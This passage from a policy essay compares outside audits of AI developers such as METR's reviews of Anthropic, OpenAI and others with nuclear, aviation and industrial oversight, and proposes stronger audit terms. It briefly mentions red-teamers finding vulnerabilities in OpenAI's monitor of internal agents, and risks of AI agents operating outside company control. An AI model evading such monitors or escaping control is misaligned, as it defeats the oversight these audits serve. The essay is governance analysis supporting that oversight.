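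These redactions seem broader than the October terms would allow. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just a few fixed categories. The study began two months before the announcement, so it may have run under older terms. METR's next risk assessment should show whether the narrower terms make much difference.

#### What followed

On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's two reports, published five days earlier, probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying it had not yet met the threshold. But Anthropic had the same data all along, and Brinsa notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had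 already named AI building AI as his first concern in September.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the study also led many readers outside the company to expect self-improving AI sooner than they had before. They changed their minds based on evidence they mostly could not see, which reflects METR's strong reputation but also means that an error would be hard for anyone else to catch.

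### OpenAI, Google and the others

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating outside the companies' control. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and saw non-public evidence about the companies' controls. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their secrets appeared in the public report but could not control METR's conclusions.

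The pilot is useful because it puts the same questions to several developers, which a review invited by a single company cannot do. It also shows that Google, Meta and OpenAI can give an outsider fairly deep access when they want to.

OpenAI has used outside evaluators for years, mostly to test particular models before release. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For GPT-5, it used the same kind of checklist as at Anthropic, and OpenAI also reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had not intended the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

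OpenAI's own account, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), describes three kinds of outside work: independent tests of its models, reviews of its testing methods, and sessions in which specialists probe a model in their field. When testers want to publish their work, OpenAI first reviews it for confidentiality and factual accuracy. All three focus much more on models and tests than on how the company makes decisions.

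In a more searching exercise in 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. The exercise was close to what the third layer of the accord calls for, since it tested whether a control worked instead of whether an argument about it was sound. INPO's evaluators routinely return to check repairs, and a second visit here would make the exercise considerably more valuable.

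Google relies more on outside testing of finished or nearly finished models. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given early access to the UK AI Security Institute and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research and the security firms Vaultis and Dreadnode. It did not describe any access comparable to METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. The best public example of deep access at Meta is its part in the METR pilot.

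Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators under the accord, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Accenture is a large consulting firm, so they could examine quite different things. The other five signatories do not seem to have named an auditor by early December, when they had only four weeks left to hire one.

### What the law requires

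The European Union comes closest to requiring outside review. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but the Act itself allows them to do this in-house.

A code of practice published in July 2025 goes further. Developers who sign it promise that qualified independent evaluators will also test these models. They can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

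Since August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers that METR lacks. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict or recall the model and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These legal powers resemble the NRC's combination of access and authority, but the Commission does not station inspectors at developers' offices and has had little time to use its powers.

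California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their use of outside review but does not require them to have any. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers that make false statements can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

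In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act largely follows California's approach and creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As enacted, it does not require an independent audit either.

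These state laws could still make voluntary reviews more reliable, because a developer that falsely claims outsiders tested a model thoroughly may now have broken the law as well as a promise.

### Government testing before release

The US government also tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), these agreements built on ones made during Joe Biden's presidency, which officials had renegotiated.

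On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. PPC Land (2026) describes this as a reversal, because on his first day back in office he had revoked a Biden order that placed requirements on developers. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that the new order also aims to reduce burdensome regulation of AI.

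Government testers can draw on classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, that a private evaluator may not legally have. They also don't depend on the developer for contracts. Under a voluntary framework, though, they see only what the developer agrees to show them, and the framework doesn't require the government to publish the results.

Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can do harm before the public uses it, for instance if someone steals it or it misbehaves while working inside the company. The sabotage reports and the study of research acceleration both dealt with such risks. A tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before launch can learn little about these risks.

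### How deep these reviews have gone

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, which grade how far anyone can rely on an audit's findings, make it easier to compare these arrangements. Each level needs more access than the one below it:

| Level | What the auditor works from | Where it stood in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to a particular system, some non-public information and the company's own statements | The best existing practice |
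| 2 | Internal records, staff and systems, with enough direct evidence to check most statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Access wide enough to uncover deliberate concealment | Very difficult at best |
| 4 | Continuous verification that should hold up even against a determined deceiver | Not feasible |

Brundage and colleagues proposed level one as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. They did not think it was enough for the companies with the most capable models, so they wanted those companies to move to level two soon.

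METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report fits level one fairly well. METR examined one argument about two models, relied heavily on written answers and could not verify some important figures. The reviewers of the misalignment section in 2026 had less access because they saw only a report.

The eleven-week study in 2026 was closer to level two. METR worked with internal data, interviewed about 15 people and made its own estimates instead of checking Anthropic's. But the study covered only one subject and Anthropic could drop part of the plan, so I would put it between the two levels. That is still considerably more than any developer had publicly allowed a year earlier.

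Level three would need much more than extra weeks and interviews. To find something a company was hiding, an auditor would have to choose which records to pull and which employees to question, and be sure that the model under test was the one the company actually used. Anthropic's October terms give METR some of this freedom by letting its staff look around inside the company and talk to people without making a formal request each time. But an employee with orders to keep quiet could still withhold information from them.

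The accord does not mention levels. An auditor hired by 31 December could satisfy it with a level-one review, or with something shallower, such as a few weeks spent checking that the company's controls match its own description of them. The plans the six companies are due to announce by the same date cover technical controls, so they need not include how much access the auditors will get.

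## Which features carry over to AI developers

Here are the answers to the five questions for each arrangement, with AI developers in the last three rows.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Who hears the findings | If the operator ignores them | Can the operator withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO sends the team; members pay pooled dues | Plant data, staff at work, simulator drills | The utility and its insurer; all the chief executives see the grade | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance | Legally yes, but insurance would be hard to get |
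| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC; owners pay compulsory fees | Whatever regular employees can reach | The NRC and the public, except security details | More inspection, fines, shutdown | No |
| Airline audits (IOSA) | Usually the airline, from accredited firms | Manuals, records, staff | The airline, IATA and partners the airline approves | The airline loses its place on the registry | Yes, but it would lose IATA membership and perhaps partners |
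| ICAO audits of governments | ICAO, from its regular budget | Laws, files, offices, restricted areas | Other governments; the public sees part | Other governments may restrict its airlines | In principle, though nearly all take part |
| Cockpit observers (LOSA) | The airline and its pilots' union; most observers are the airline's own pilots | Ordinary flights | The airline, without pilots' names | Nothing | Yes |
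| Boeing's delegated staff, 2016 | Boeing | Designs and test evidence | Boeing, and the FAA if someone tells it | The FAA can refuse the certificate | Boeing needs the certificate, whoever makes the findings |
| BP's refinery panel | BP chose and paid the members but could not dismiss them | Five refineries, 700 interviews, most documents | The public | Bad publicity, yearly reports by a monitor | It could have refused at the start |
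| Offshore audits | The company, from accredited firms | The safety management system | The company and the regulator | The regulator can act | It can leave the industry's Center but still needs the audit |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | The company | Headquarters and some plants | Mainly the company | It risks its certificate | Yes, by leaving the association |
| Safety Board for weapons sites | The president and the Senate; the government pays | Nearly everything by law, less in practice since late 2025 | The Secretary, Congress and the public | The Secretary must explain himself, but faces no penalty | No, but officials have refused access |
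| Gujarat pollution audits | The plant; in the experiment, researchers chose and a central fund paid | Waste water and chimney gases | The plant and the regulator | The regulator can close the plant | No |
| Brumadinho dam | Vale | The dam's data | Vale | Without a signature, the mine must stop | It could hire another firm |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR, whose donors pay | Internal data, tools and staff, within limits | Anthropic and, after redactions, the public | Published criticism | Yes |
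| The accord's auditor | Each company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | No penalty | Yes |
| The European Commission's AI powers | The Commission | The model, including its source code | The Commission | Restriction, recall, fines | Only by leaving the European market |

Every arrangement that got a reluctant operator to change put at risk something the operator needed, such as the licence held by Palo Verde's owner or Korean Air's partnerships with other airlines. METR has seen more inside Anthropic than most hired auditors see of their clients, but it cannot threaten Anthropic with a comparable loss. Whether AI developers could face that kind of pressure depends on conditions that existed to varying degrees in the older industries.

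### Shared fate

Utilities founded INPO because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers are in a similar position, since one company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in some of his recommendations.

The nuclear history suggests that a shared fate is not enough by itself. From 1975 federal law made reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, but they didn't set up INPO until after Three Mile Island. A shared fate can also make companies want to keep failings quiet. After the accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose mistakes by both. According to Trout, the two settled abruptly under pressure from other reactor owners, who wanted to avoid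 more bad publicity.

AI developers depend on one another's safety, but less than the utilities did. A catastrophe at one developer would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But unlike the utilities, they compete for the same customers, so a company could gain from a rival's smaller accident. Even if every developer means well, one misjudgment is enough to cause a disaster when each decides for itself whether a powerful model is safe to release.

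### Few operators

INPO's annual meeting works because the group is small enough for everyone in the room to see who is doing badly. INPO has 22 members and the AI developers' accord has six, so the accord is also small enough for now. But peer pressure within the accord would not reach Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer, because none of them is a member.

Auditors also depend more on each operator when there are few of them. An audit firm with two of the six companies as clients would lose half its business in the field if one left. The utilities avoided this problem by paying into a common fund.

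### Insurance

Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance, and INPO's grades affect what they pay for it. Insurers also influence governments. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that state and local governments almost always adopt certain model codes because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them and base prices on those grades.

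The type of insurer matters too. Three Mile Island had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer, but this did not prevent the accident. Trout thinks insurers owned by their policyholders do better, because the policyholders can put pressure on one another and are less able to hide risks from the insurer.

AI developers face little of this pressure from insurers. Insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

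The largest developers may also be too rich to need insurance. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. In 2025 he thought a sudden liability of that size could bankrupt Anthropic, but the company has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A company that can pay such a claim itself has less reason to do what an insurer asks.

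Trout therefore wants the law to make a few major developers insure against catastrophes. They would buy cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, and could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. This would be fairly close to the utilities' arrangement. But the insurer would have no record of past catastrophes to base its prices on, and might badly underestimate a danger nobody had thought of.

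### A regulator in reserve

Peach Bottom's owner resisted INPO for more than two years and changed course only after the NRC closed the plant. Trout cites research arguing that utilities keep policing themselves partly because they always face the threat of stricter regulation.

That threat is weak for American AI developers, and hard to judge. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day the companies signed the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

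As Stan notes, the task force that agreed the December deadlines has a powerful chairman, the director of national intelligence. But Congress has not given the task force, or any agency, a role like the NRC's. The European Commission comes closer, although it has barely begun to use its powers.

### Agreed standards

Airlines can share one audit only because they agree on what it should test, and INPO also works from a common standard.

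AI developers have no such standard. Under the accord, each company is due to have its own minimum standards by 31 January 2027, so two companies could both pass their audits while taking very different precautions. But standards that companies agree on together can be weak. In offshore drilling, the industry's proposed standards drifted towards what almost every company could already meet.

Trout points out a legal reason for such drift. Courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing its conduct with the usual practice in its industry. Companies can therefore limit their liability by keeping that practice undemanding, and an insurer that covered them all would have the same incentive. Trout prefers a rule that would make developers pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been, which would largely remove this incentive.

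### Qualified reviewers

Gujarat had plenty of audit firms to assign at random, and INPO can borrow staff from its members. AI has far fewer qualified reviewers, and the companies under review also want to hire them.

Large consulting firms could supply more people quickly, but most of those people would know more about checking procedures than about testing models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations combine their expertise for one audit, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between AI companies and auditors. A waiting period would protect auditors' independence but worsen the shortage at first.

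### Protection of secrets

If secrecy made outside review impossible, nobody could review the safety of nuclear weapons plants. The Safety Board's staff do so with security clearances.

AI developers have shown that they can protect secrets during a review. METR's rules on confidentiality and Anthropic's limits on redaction are a reasonable start, but no neutral party decides which redactions are justified. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share directly with the auditor. The auditor would then need some assurance about that AI, especially if it came from the company under review.

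### What researchers recommend

Several groups of researchers have drawn on other industries to suggest how outsiders should oversee AI developers. Simpson and colleagues are the most favourable to voluntary schemes. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. They argue that consortia can use companies' own expertise to reduce risks without overburdening the companies. INPO's record partly supports this, but INPO was backed by an insurer and a regulator.

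Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, not just its models. Besides an overseer for auditors, they recommend an accreditation scheme and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. This would give governments the same kind of leverage that Delta had over Korean Air.

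Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studied seven American schemes that make companies adopt security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such a scheme needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Schemes that were weak in any of these had more gaps in security. The report then compares four approaches for AI:

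| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new institute inspects developers and can suspend their operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| Industry certification | A consortium certifies developers and can withdraw the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
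| Self-regulation | Companies choose their own practices, with some government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements and concern security, such as preventing the theft of a model. It is easier to write standards for security than for how well a model will behave. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one approach for all circumstances, but they say that strict, government-led standards may be justified if AI could eventually cause a catastrophe.

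The accord falls between the last two approaches because it requires an outside auditor but has no common standard and no certificate that can be withdrawn. INPO's example suggests that an industry scheme can do better than "medium-low" if members need it for their insurance, but the rating seems about right for schemes without such an incentive.

### Models that change within weeks

The NRC knows a lot about how a reactor's parts fail, because a reactor may run for decades with much the same equipment. An AI developer may change its model within weeks, and nobody has decades of records on how such models fail. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days.

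They propose reviewing the things that change faster more often. Auditors would study a company's management and safety culture in depth from time to time, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks to monitor the model itself. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when one of those assumptions stopped being true. For example, a finding that a filter blocks questions about nerve agents would lapse if the company replaced the filter.

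This reply is persuasive for much of the work. Many of the failures in the older industries, such as those at Peach Bottom and BP, came from managers and habits, which change more slowly than software. Aircraft designs can also change quickly, as MCAS did. Boeing's overseers at the FAA did not get prompt notice of changes, which an AI auditor would need.

The NRC's colour grades do not carry over, because no one can yet calculate how much a faulty safeguard adds to the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. INPO's two-year interval between evaluations does not carry over either, because AI changes too quickly. A visitor's report may be out of date before it is published, which strengthens the case for reviewers who stay on site.

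### Rivals in the same room

Peer evaluators from competing AI companies might learn valuable secrets. Their employers might also use the evaluations to agree on prices or product delays, which competition law forbids. These risks were smaller for utilities, which competed little with each other.

Airline audits are a better model for AI developers. Airlines compete on many routes but accept a common audit by private firms or IATA. METR's pilot with four AI companies in early 2026 worked similarly, so no company had to open its files to a rival.

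Developers can still exchange warnings. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes its efforts to share information about risks and stresses that reporting channels need a precise scope. A narrow scope makes it harder to slip commercial matters into a safety discussion. Trout thinks compulsory insurance could also protect cooperation on safety from competition law. These measures would not stop companies from quietly agreeing on weak standards, so outsiders should help write the standards and the public should be able to read them.

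### Misleading nuclear analogies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has many ordinary uses, whereas a nuclear weapon has a narrow purpose. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

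Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the things compared differ a great deal, for instance by showing what would not work. INPO's use of engineers from other companies depended on the utilities competing very little with each other, so the comparison is a reason not to copy that feature in AI.

Many of the critics are also discussing the different problem of how international inspectors could find AI that a government wants to hide. That problem doesn't arise for an auditor at OpenAI or Google, who already knows where the company is. For safety rules within a country, the works Hatz reviewed are fairly optimistic about adapting what other industries do. Some suggest that private auditors check companies' management and security while a public body tests AI's most dangerous abilities.

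There is some reason to doubt confident predictions based on these precedents. We can't know how safe US nuclear plants would have been in the 1980s without the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and a few famous cases may not be typical. Comparing industries helps, because a feature that mattered in nuclear power, aviation and drilling is less likely to be peculiar to reactors.

### Rewriting the accord's audit

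Suppose one of the six companies wanted its new auditor to match INPO. These are the main terms it would need:

| Term | Who could put it in place |
|---|---|
| The company opens its data for two weeks and lets about 20 reviewers watch staff work for two more | The company alone |
| The reviewers brief the chief executive in person and grade the company from 1 to 5 | The company alone |
| The company answers every finding in writing, and the next team checks the repairs | The company alone |
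| The reviewers follow the company's data between visits | The company alone |
| The reviewers apply a common written standard that goes beyond the law | The companies together |
| A common body picks the reviewers and pays them from members' dues | The companies together |
| All the chief executives see one another's grades | The companies together |
| An insurer sees the report and charges more for a bad grade | A willing insurer, and probably a law that makes companies buy cover |
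| A regulator that can stop the work stands behind the reviewers | Law |

An AI company could therefore give reviewers most of the access that INPO has, but it could create little of the same pressure by itself. That pressure requires its competitors to be graded too, and they may not want to be. The company should also improve on INPO's timetable by inviting the reviewers back for every major model.

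Matching a resident inspector would require fewer agreements with competitors and much more law:

| Term | Who could put it in place |
|---|---|
| Inspectors have a private office on site and can go wherever regular employees can | The company alone |
| Staff may speak to them in private and may not warn colleagues that they have arrived | The company alone |
| The public can read the findings, except for security details | The company alone |
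| A government agency chooses the inspectors and limits how long they stay | Law |
| The company owes fees whatever the inspectors find | Law |
| The inspectors stay even if the company wants them gone | Law |
| Serious findings lead to more inspection and, if necessary, an order to stop | Law |
| The government can prosecute people who mislead the inspectors | Law |

A contract can reproduce some of the legal terms. The company could appoint its auditor for five years, pay the fees in advance to a third party, and give up the right to dismiss the auditor without good cause, as BP did with its panel. It could also promise not to release a model until its board had answered any serious finding in writing. The company might still break the contract and pay damages, or decline to renew it, so these terms would make withdrawal expensive but not prevent it.

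Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for some of the terms that require legislation. In an essay on 30 November 2026, he asked for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Ortutay reports that he also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety improvements. Congress would have to pass such a law, but Anthropic could write every term marked "the company alone" into its auditors' contracts by 31 December.
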